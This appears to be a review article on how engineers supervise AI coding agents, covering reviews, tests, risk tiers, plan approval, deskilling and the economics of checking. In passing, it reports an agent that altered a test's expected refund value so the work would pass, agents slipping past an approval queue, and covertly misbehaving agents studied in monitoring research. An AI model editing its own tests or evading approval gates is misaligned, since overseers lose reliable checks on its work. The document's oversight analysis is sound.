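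AI reviewers can miss the same bug because they read the same misleading text. In one benchmark task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both described the code as working correctly. Combining reviews from three different models found no more bugs than combining three from the same model, which gives little support to some developers' practice of using a model from a different company to avoid shared mistakes. Either combination cost more than three times as much as a single review. Asking one model for a more comprehensive list of bugs, ranked by severity, helped more and cost about the same as a single review, although it barely helped Claude Opus 5.

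Different systems complemented each other better in Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Combining the systems' comments also combines their false alarms, which Litvak didn't count. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Failing to handle a dropped connection is a similar error in code, because something is missing but nothing looks wrong.

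Human reviewers may contribute more when they work separately. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes research on formal code inspections which found that reviewers discovered most defects while preparing alone rather than in the meeting that followed.

### Tests that make faults visible

A test gives the same result however tired the reviewer is. It can also make a silent defect obvious, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment handled obvious defects much better than silent ones.

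An *acceptance test* sets out what the finished work must do. A test for the payment feature might cut the connection just after the customer clicks "Pay", retry the order and check that the customer is charged exactly once. An engineer who writes the test before the agent starts has to think about the requirement without seeing a plausible solution, and the agent can't design the test around its own code. The team should prevent agents from editing these tests. Otherwise, an agent may change the expected result, as the one in the refund example did.

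At a June 2026 meeting in Switzerland, senior practitioners repeatedly described verification as the new bottleneck in software, according to *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), an account of the meeting by the consultancy Thoughtworks. Several pointed out that nobody in the room could cite data on how many defects manual review catches. Kamalı and colleagues do mention a 1976 report that inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing, but those inspections were structured meetings with trained moderators and checklists, unlike a quick look at a pull request.

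Participants recommended *characterisation tests* for teams replacing old software. The team records what the existing system does with many inputs, then checks that the new version does the same. These tests are useful when nobody remembers the original requirements, but they can't catch faults copied from the old system, like those in Cloudflare's rewrite. Participants therefore combined them with a mathematical analysis of the code and trials on production data.

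*Mutation testing* checks how well tests detect faults. A tool introduces a small fault into the code, runs the tests and records whether any fail, then removes the fault and tries another. In the refund code, the tool might change "within 30 days" to "within fewer than 30 days". If every test still passes, no test covers a return on the thirtieth day, and the engineer can add one. Rerunning the tests for each fault can take a long time. Some changes also make no difference to how the program behaves, so an engineer can waste time looking for a test that can't exist.

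Mutation testing checks whether tests fail when the code changes, but not whether they expect the right result. It would miss the error made by the agent that changed the expected refund from £7.50 to £10, because that test would still fail if the refund became £9. It also alters only existing code, so it won't reveal that everyone forgot to handle dropped connections. Thoughtworks recommends it for unfamiliar AI-written code but gives no figures on how many defects it catches.

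### Committing to a judgement first

*Cognitive forcing* makes people think about a problem themselves before they can accept a system's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right 75% of the time.

Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they gave their own answer first, clicked a button to see the advice, or waited 30 seconds for it. The three designs worked about equally well, so the table combines them.

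| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people without any AI did much better. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, people with a forcing design did slightly worse when the AI was right, choosing correctly about 67% of the time compared with 72%. Forcing is therefore most useful where following bad advice does far more harm than rejecting good advice.

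Participants found the forcing designs more complex. People who liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a company that chooses a design by user satisfaction may choose a worse one. Waiting 30 seconds before each of 50 permission prompts would also take 25 minutes of an engineer's time.

Forcing people to think about an agent's plan has worked less well. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another answered "what if" questions about it, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

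People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who answered "what if" questions, but neither group clearly differed from people who got no questions. In a statistical model that adjusted for personal traits, the assumptions group was the least accurate. The questions didn't measurably increase mental load. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, even though the people who answered them accepted faulty work more often than the assumptions group.

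Before reading the agent's summary, a code reviewer could write down one way the change might fail and a test for it. This resembles what the successful participants did in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has shown that requiring it works. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type something meaningless to get past a required question like this. Jarmak suggests asking for evidence about the particular change, because a reviewer can tick a box marked "reviewed" without checking anything.

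### Sorting changes by risk

These extra steps would be too much work for every change. Meta sorts its changes by risk and lets some skip human review, as Adams, Banga and colleagues describe in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026). The company built the system because the share of changes that people reviewed within a day was falling.

Many of Meta's AI-written changes come from runbooks, which are standing instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies for automatic approval after 60 days with no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers. A statistical model then estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident. By default, only the lowest-risk 20% of changes can continue, or 50% for runbooks with a strong record. An AI reviewer must also classify every part of the change as safe. A person can still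 reject the change during a delay after approval.

Some code never qualifies, including code that falls under financial reporting rules. Meta also excludes runbooks with "test" in their names, so that agents don't alter tests without human oversight.

The system has reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth of the production incident rate. These ratios can't show that skipping human review was harmless, because the system had selected those changes for being safe. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the model flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then have an incident rate about one fourteenth as high as the flagged group, even if people reviewed both groups in the same way. For a fair test, Meta would have to send a random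 selection of its low-risk changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

A smaller team can set up tiers without a statistical model. For each kind of change, it can ask how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it and how soon someone would notice. The online shop might decide on these tiers:

| Tier | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No human reader | Correcting a help page | Tests and an AI reviewer, with a person reading one in twenty at random |
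| Ordinary review | Adding a filter to the product list | One colleague reads the change |
| Close review | Changing the refund code | An engineer who knows payments approves the plan, writes acceptance tests and reads the change |
| Approval every time | Deleting customer records | A named person approves the action just before it happens |

The team should start with strict oversight and relax it for one kind of change at a time. Jarmak points out that hundreds of successful service restarts don't show that an agent can safely replace passwords. The team should also count how often reviewers correct a change before approving it. If reviewers approve every database query but always fix the date range first, the 100% approval rate overstates the agent's reliability.

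A clean record can be weak evidence of reliability. After 100 changes without a fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as 3%, and it takes about 300 faultless changes to lower that limit to 1%. Jarmak therefore recommends always keeping human approval for irreversible actions that could do a lot of damage.

The team should also try to get a forbidden action through its own system. Jarmak built an approval queue and later discovered that agents could get past it, because some scripts let actions proceed when a component was missing.

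### Approving plans and irreversible steps

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), only 30.8% of software practitioners reviewed an agent's changes step by step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) discusses how even careful step-by-step checking can fail, because the information a reviewer needs may not be in the step being checked. An agent at the shop might ask to export a list of orders and later ask to send a file to a supplier. Each request is routine, but together they could give customers' addresses to an outsider. An engineer who sees the whole plan is more likely to notice.

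Plan approval works best alongside separate confirmation of irreversible steps, since an agent may depart from its plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends both, along with designing agents to prefer actions that people can undo, such as saving a draft instead of sending a message. For other actions, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes using fixed rules to block the most dangerous and approve the safest, with a person deciding on the remainder. The rules block harmless work if their categories are too broad, and take a lot of work to keep up to date if the categories are too fine.

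In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred working this way. Such checks can save time because people catch mistakes before the agent builds on them. These results cover only speed and preference, so they don't show that people miss fewer errors overall.

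Checking an agent's plan should help engineers catch misunderstandings about the goal, but they still need tests and code review because the agent can write faulty code from a sound plan.

### Planted faults and changes of routine

A team can put a known fault into a change and see whether the reviewer notices. Finding a fault now and then may keep reviewers looking, since people in visual search experiments missed far more targets when targets were rare. The team also learns how much its reviewers miss. If they catch 12 of 20 planted faults and 6 real ones, there were probably about 10 real faults, 4 of which got through. This estimate is rough, because 12 out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate from about 39% to 78%. It also assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones.

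Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose treating the planted faults a reviewer misses as a signal that they need a break, different work or retraining, but don't test the idea. They also warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers may then concentrate on the kinds of faults their managers tend to plant. The team must also remove every planted fault before the code goes live.

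Varied reliability has stronger laboratory support, because it kept people alert in the 1993 flight simulation. But it would not be sensible to make agents less reliable just to keep reviewers alert. Planted faults may achieve some of the same effect without harming the real work.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between tasks and having them do some work without AI, which may keep them alert as well as in practice. They present this as an untested proposal.

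Labelling AI-written code may help too. Jarmak describes a 2024 laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 developers searched and checked more when they knew that a model had written the code. They also repaired it better, but with more mental effort. The label would probably lose its effect in a team where agents write nearly everything.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these remedies are necessary because the way companies build agents makes people worse at supervising them. Developers mostly judge an agent by its speed, accuracy and output, and leave oversight to the user. The user must then pursue a goal, approve actions and follow a long stream of steps that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. As people get used to approving actions, they think less critically and become less able to step in.

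The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make later oversight even weaker. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't demonstrate it in a deployed agent. Much of its evidence for declining abilities comes from self-reports and from other kinds of work, such as essay writing.

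Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines does not show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent needs the person to authorise actions. They also argue that clearer explanations and logs will not solve the problem by themselves, because people still need attention to use them, and no display can make up for exhausting shifts or targets that reward volume.

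A more optimistic view is that fewer, better-placed checks can do more than constant approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets Anthropic's usage data as a sign that oversight changes form with experience instead of disappearing. Concentrating attention also has some experimental support. Jarmak cites a 2025 study by Kale and colleagues in which sending people only the cases a monitor had flagged raised detection by about 15% compared with spreading their attention over everything. The study tested agents that misbehaved covertly, so the gain may differ for ordinary coding mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limiting which actions need approval and letting people review related actions together, but they doubt that this is enough without breaks, practice and better incentives.

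Whether reviewing fewer changes catches more defects depends largely on how well the team sorts changes by risk. Suppose agents write 1,000 changes, ten of which contain serious defects, and hurried reviewers catch three of the ten when reviewing all of them. The team then has them review only the 200 riskiest changes, which contain eight of the defects. Reviewers have five times as long for each change, and defects are four times as common among the changes they read. If they catch four of the eight, the team is better off, even though no one reviews the changes containing the other two. But if the 200 changes contain only three of the ten defects, reviewers can catch at most three, the same number as before.

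## Which skills does the role need, and can engineers keep them?

Giving reviewers fewer but riskier changes helps only if they can find the faults in those changes. Engineers who supervise agents also have to write instructions, divide up work and explain results. The table shows what each skill might look like at the online shop, with the best evidence that the skill improves results.

| Skill | Example | Evidence |
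|---|---|---|
| Specifying intent and limits | Writing "a retry must not charge the customer again" and "leave the refund code alone" before the agent starts | A modest link in one survey |
| Dividing work | Giving the form and the server code to different agents, with an agreed format for the data that passes between them | A modest link in the same survey |
| Designing checks | Cutting the connection just after the customer clicks "Pay" | An experiment with planted defects |
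| Reading unfamiliar code | Noticing that a test now expects £10.00 instead of £7.50 | The same experiment, and a survey |
| Domain knowledge | Knowing that customers sometimes order the same thing twice on purpose | Records of about 400,000 sessions |
| Judging when to look closer | Skimming a change to a help page but tracing every line that charges a card | Proposed, but not measured in engineers |
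| Explaining results | Telling the product manager which customers would get a wrong refund and what nobody has checked yet | Proposed, but not measured in engineers |

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who tested for a specific risk or knew more Python fixed more silent defects.

Many published lists of skills lack such evidence. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) reviews 23 studies and proposes four core competencies: stating intent, verifying results, orchestrating several agents and exercising accountable judgement. Alenezi's later paper, *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work*, sorts skills into five categories and offers nine propositions for other researchers to test. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) adds judging when not to delegate, and calls for research on how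 to teach it. These lists are sensible, but Alenezi did not measure in either paper whether engineers with these skills do better work.

### Does it help more to know the code or the business?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model used each transcript to rate the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. By this definition, a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust is a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python is an expert if they can state exactly which rules a script must enforce and catch the month-end case it gets wrong.

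A session counted as a verified success if the model classified the user's aim as achieved and the transcript contained at least one piece of concrete evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. These rates are adjusted for the type of work, its subject and estimated value, the month, and whether the user worked in software. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so people seem to need working knowledge of the subject more than mastery.

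Expertise also helped when a session ran into trouble. Verified success in those sessions rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Among novices, 19% of troubled sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, but Anthropic suggests this may only be because managers are more likely to tell Claude when they have what they asked for. Anthropic concludes that success depends more on understanding the problem than on training in coding.

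That conclusion may be too strong. Models rated both the users' expertise and the results from the same transcripts. A user who asks for a test looks more expert for asking, and the session is then more likely to contain a passing test that verifies success. Some of the link between expertise and success may therefore come from how Anthropic measured them. Occupation is also a poor guide to coding ability, since many scientists and financial analysts have programmed for years. A lawyer's script for finding missing clauses in contracts may also be easier to write than a change to a payment system.

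The study also can't show who catches silent defects. The shop's first payment repair passed its tests but still allowed double charges, and it could easily have counted as a verified success in the study. Programming skill did matter in the experiment that counted such defects. An accountant may therefore get a useful script from an agent but be unable to tell whether it is safe to rely on. The shop would want someone who knows both payments and programming to approve its payment code.

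The data support the case for learning to specify work well. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for a novice. Better instructions get an agent to do more work, which also means there is more to check.

### Careful readers report fewer bugs

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, about how they work with AI. Only 25% said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it straight away. All but one had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

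People who read more carefully reported accepting such code less often (a rank correlation of −0.53) and were less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (−0.68). People who broke complex tasks into smaller ones, or planned their prompts, were also less inclined to relax their scrutiny when the AI sounded confident, though these links were weaker (−0.40 and −0.36). The two weaker correlations are the table's only outcome data on specifying and dividing work, and they concern people's attitudes to the AI's answers rather than bugs.

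All these answers come from one questionnaire, so some of the pattern may reflect personality. A conscientious developer may plan well, read carefully and work on better-run projects. But developers who read carelessly may never hear about some of the bugs they let through, which would make careful reading look less useful than it is.

About one in ten people with up to seven years of programming experience read every line thoroughly, compared with about half of those with eight years or more. Good judgement may take that long to develop. But everyone in the more experienced group learned to program well before AI assistants were common, so they may have kept an older habit. If so, today's juniors won't necessarily become careful readers as they gain experience.

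The researchers also watched 14 developers build a small web application with their own AI tools and, partway through, asked each one to explain, fix or change part of it. Developers who had written the relevant code themselves found the right file immediately, while three others couldn't find it. Two who had typed almost none of their code were just as quick, because their teams' instruction files had made the agent organise it in a way they already knew. Shared conventions are therefore a fairly low-effort way to make unfamiliar code easier to read.

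Latif and colleagues conclude that how well developers understood the code depended on whether they had written it, had read it deliberately or knew its conventions, rather than on seniority. This is less certain because all three developers who got lost in their study were juniors, although an intern was among those who went straight to the right file.

The paper's title refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes what they want and leaves the code to the AI. Latif and colleagues found that vibe coding rewards a second kind of expertise, in working with the AI, although its promoters say it makes expertise less important. Some senior engineers lack this second kind, and one participant with 14 years of experience admitted to not having much "AI literacy". Another said that their company now assesses job applicants on the quality of their prompts. There is more evidence for choosing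 applicants who read code carefully than for choosing those who write good prompts.

### Do skills fade when agents do the work?

Engineers learned to judge code largely by writing and repairing it, and they now delegate that work. Bainbridge described the same loss of practice in industrial plants. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decay of an acquired skill through lack of use. Deskilling is fairly easy to detect because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. The remedy is also simple in principle, since they can start practising again.

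The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews Budzyń and colleagues' study of four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

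This was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so differences between the two groups of patients could explain some of the fall. However, the later group contained more men, in whom doctors found adenomas more often, which makes the fall more striking. The researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect how many adenomas they find. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

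*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The researchers recorded how often thirteen doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres across 5,013 colonoscopies, performed in three phases.

| | Before AI | With AI | After giving up AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
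| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations while doing others without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps. An engineer who uses agents every day and occasionally has to manage without them is more like the Polish doctors.

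*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The common claim that AI is deskilling doctors therefore relies heavily on one study of 19 people.

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even though they rarely practised flying without automatic guidance. They had more trouble keeping track of the flight and planning ahead. When the flight computer was unavailable, only one of the 16 navigated an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error.

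The pilots also struggled to investigate faults. The researchers switched off the automatic warnings and made the altimeter lag behind the aircraft's true height. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked the other altimeters. The other five all strayed from their assigned altitude. An engineer may likewise find it easier to notice something odd in a pull request than to follow it up.

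Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). But the study didn't measure the same pilots earlier, so it can't show that their skills had declined. People whose minds wander may make more mistakes regardless of how they use automation.

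Handling skills can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who fly few approaches each month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. If the same is true of programming, an engineer who stops writing code can lose skill even after twenty years of experience.

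The evidence that experienced engineers are losing skills is weaker. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, 28% of respondents felt their skills were eroding, but nobody tested those skills.

### Learning a new library with and without AI

There is better evidence on how AI affects learning a new skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once, such as downloading one file while processing another. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks. All of them could read instructions and search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

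The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. (The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked participants to find and explain errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

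The gap is probably partly due to participants without AI running into more errors (a median of three, compared with one for those with AI). Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so participants had to learn the relevant concept to continue. With AI, the code usually ran the first time, so participants didn't have to find out why it might fail.

The AI group's results also depended on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns.

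| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
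| Repeatedly had it check or repair their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. People who had the assistant debug their code spent the most time and learned the least. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to quiz scores.

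Asking questions may protect learning, but this can't be concluded from the table. The study randomly assigned only access to AI, and participants chose how to use it. People who were more curious or already understood more may have asked better questions, and would perhaps have scored well anyway. Some of the groups are also tiny.

The study lasted about an hour and tested what people remembered straight afterwards, so it doesn't show what happens over a year at work. Participants also had no need to use Trio again. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than their chat assistant did, because an agent requires even less involvement. This is plausible but untested.

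*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People solved some puzzles alone, then others with AI available on request, then a final set alone. They asked for help more often when asking cost them less, and those who asked did worse on the final set. People who find puzzles difficult are probably more likely to ask, which may explain some of the difference.

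### Where will experienced engineers come from?

A junior engineer at the online shop might once have spent the first year correcting the date on receipts, adding missing tests and tracing failed payments through the logs. This work wasn't very valuable to the shop in itself, but someone who has traced twenty failed payments knows that connections drop and customers click twice, and will think of both when reviewing an agent's work. An agent can now do most of those tasks in minutes, so the shop has little reason to give them to a junior.

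One developer quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of online discussions among developers, called the problem a "Catch-22", because using AI well takes experience that people used to get by working without it. The developer asked, "how are we going to get new experienced engineers?" A respondent in the study by Latif and colleagues said that in their first month at work, they submitted code that AI had mostly written and couldn't explain in code review why it was structured that way. They had to go back and learn how it worked.

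*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on the practice, warns that companies that stop hiring juniors will have no senior developers in five to ten years. It cites payroll data showing that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 20% since late 2022. The prediction is rather pessimistic because it assumes that nobody finds another way to train people. But each company has a reason to leave the training of juniors to others, since it can save the cost and later hire seniors trained elsewhere.

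Companies are also unlikely to find the problem in the data they already collect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage records show people applying the skills they have, but not whether they are gaining new ones. Anthropic's analysis found that experts get more from an agent than novices do, but did not show whether any of those novices are becoming experts. A junior who delegates everything can deliver as much finished code as one who is learning quickly. Managers can check for deskilling by comparing people's current performance with their past performance, but this doesn't work for people who never learned the skill.

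### How can engineers stay in practice?

Aviation has the most developed response to skill loss. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, the US aviation regulator has repeatedly told airlines that pilots must keep up their manual flying skills and continually check that the automation's outputs are reasonable. An engineering team could similarly reserve some bugs for people to fix without an agent. *Flying the Needles* supports this indirectly, since it found that recent practice was what mattered.

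The practice has to be varied, though. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled simulated failures no better than the other pilots they tested. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. A team that always practises with the same database outage may likewise learn to handle that outage but few other problems.

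People may also avoid practicing without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of those asked to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second pilot, after a clearer warning. These were paid volunteers with little reason to care about learning, but an engineer with a deadline also has reasons to use AI when told not to. Making AI slightly less convenient during training might help, since people in the logic-puzzle experiment asked for it less when it cost more.

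Another option is to test engineers without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people who practised on the programming contest site Codeforces between 2018 and 2025. Among most users, a style of practice associated with AI was linked to slower improvement. This link was absent among those on the rosters of two major competitions, one for university students and one for school pupils. The paper's explanation is that people qualify for these competitions on their own skill, so the tests select those who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. Employers can use such tests to see who has learned, but the tests don't by themselves teach anyone. The results are also associations, and competitive programmers are unusually motivated.

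Universities could also change their assessments. Alenezi describes a proposal to have students defend AI-written work aloud and show their reasoning. A team could do the same by asking juniors to explain each pull request before anyone merges it, including what would happen if one of its assumptions were wrong. This would give juniors practice in explaining results and show reviewers what the juniors haven't understood. It would also take time from senior engineers, who already have more to review.

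None of the sources that recommend these measures for software teams tested whether trained engineers later caught more of an agent's mistakes than untrained engineers did.

### Which skills can engineers afford to lose?

Engineers don't need to preserve every skill. Once compilers could produce the low-level instructions that processors execute, most programmers stopped writing them, and few people regard this as a loss. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because anyone can correct a syntax error with a search or a question to an AI. They expect understanding a system's design to matter more than remembering the exact form of a command.

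The comparison with compilers is limited because programmers can usually trust a compiler to translate their code correctly and rarely need to check its output, whereas they do need to check an agent's. An engineer who has forgotten how to write a date in Python will notice immediately and look it up, but one who has forgotten that a payment can succeed after the connection drops won't know there is anything to look up. It therefore seems safest to give up skills whose absence is obvious and to keep practising those needed to notice a problem.

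Engineers may also need to keep fewer skills. In Anthropic's data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. This may mean that agents make fewer obvious mistakes, or that people began using them for other things. Either way, debugging remains useful for the faults that agents miss, although engineers will get less practice at it.

Engineers can also learn from agents. A junior engineer can ask why the payment code uses a unique order number, then follow up with a question that might have felt too basic for a busy colleague. Some of the highest scorers in Shen and Tamkin's AI group asked questions like these, and the paper notes that ChatGPT and Claude Code have modes designed for learning. The study didn't test those modes or compare help from AI with help from an experienced colleague.

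People don't always learn from good assistance, however. Pedersen and colleagues expected doctors to keep finding more polyps after they stopped using AI, but the less experienced doctors' improvement didn't clearly last. The AI had marked possible polyps on the screen without explaining anything, so people might learn more from an agent that explains its work.

*Agents That Teach* (2026) argues that coding agents should help developers keep learning. Developers used to pick up a lot incidentally while searching for answers, comparing solutions and writing fixes they could justify, and an agent that goes straight to the fix removes those steps. At the shop, a teaching agent might ask the engineer to predict what a dropped connection will do before the agent reveals the answer. This would take extra effort, as did the designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested to make people think before seeing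 an AI's advice. An engineer with three other agents waiting might well switch the questions off.

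## When is human checking worth its cost, and what does that mean for jobs?

Keeping engineers able to check an agent's work costs money, and so does the checking itself. A simple rule gives a first idea of when to pay for it. Reviewing a change is worthwhile if:

chance of a serious defect × chance that the review catches it × loss avoided > cost of the review

Suppose 4% of an agent's changes contain a serious defect, a reviewer catches 40% of these, and each catch saves the company $2,000. A review then saves 0.04 × 0.40 × $2,000 = $32 on average. If the reviewer's time costs $30 per review, the average net gain is only $2.

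If complacency lowers the detection rate to 14%, the same review is worth about $11, and the company loses about $19 on each review. The reviewer has to catch at least 37.5% of the defects to justify the cost. These numbers are invented, but both detection rates are close to those in the experiments with silent defects (39%) and dangerous commands (13.6%).

A reviewer who only skims also spends less time. If a skim costs $7.50 and catches 14% of the defects, it gains the company $3.70 per change, compared with $2 for a careful review. Some of the decline in human review at the company that He and colleagues studied could therefore have been sensible.

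Rare disasters change whether human checking is worth its cost. Suppose one change in 2,000 also contains a defect that would cost $400,000, such as a leak of customers' card details, and that reviewers catch such defects at the same rate as others.

| | Careful review | Skim |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $30.00 | $7.50 |
| Defects caught | 40% | 14% |
| Value from ordinary defects | $32.00 | $11.20 |
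| Value from the rare defect | $80.00 | $28.00 |
| Net gain, ordinary defects only | $2.00 | $3.70 |
| Net gain, both kinds | $82.00 | $31.70 |

Careful review is now clearly better. But a team that merges 500 changes a year would get one of these defects every four years on average, and in 78% of years it would get none. A team that judged from its own records would therefore usually conclude that skimming is enough.

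The value of a review to the company also depends on who bears the loss. If customers bear three quarters of the $2,000, the company saves only $500 by catching an ordinary defect, and a careful review is worth $8 to it.

### A model in which checking becomes the bottleneck

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work about as well as people.) They compare two costs for every task. The cost of automating it is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so doubling computing power halves the cost. The cost of having a person verify the result is:

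wage × time until the truth comes out / experience of the checker

A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, but it may take years to find out that an investment was bad. The wait is a burden because someone remains responsible for the error until it is found.

In the model, companies automate a task if automation costs less than a person's wage, and they can afford to verify it if verification costs less than a fixed budget. These two conditions give four kinds of task, shown here with examples from the online shop.

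| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | *Safe Industrial Zone*: renaming a function, where tests quickly show whether anything broke | *Runaway Risk Zone*: payment code whose faults take months to surface |
| **Expensive to automate** | *Human Artisan Zone*: installing a card reader at a shop counter | *Pure Tacit Zone*: deciding which country to expand into |

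As computing power grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Human time and experience grow slowly, so tasks don't move from right to left in the same way. Agents therefore do more and more work that people lack the time or experience to check.

Companies have a reason to release unchecked work, because each pays the full cost of its own checking but bears only part of the harm when unchecked work fails. The smaller its share of the harm, the less a company spends on checking, and a company that bears none doesn't check at all.

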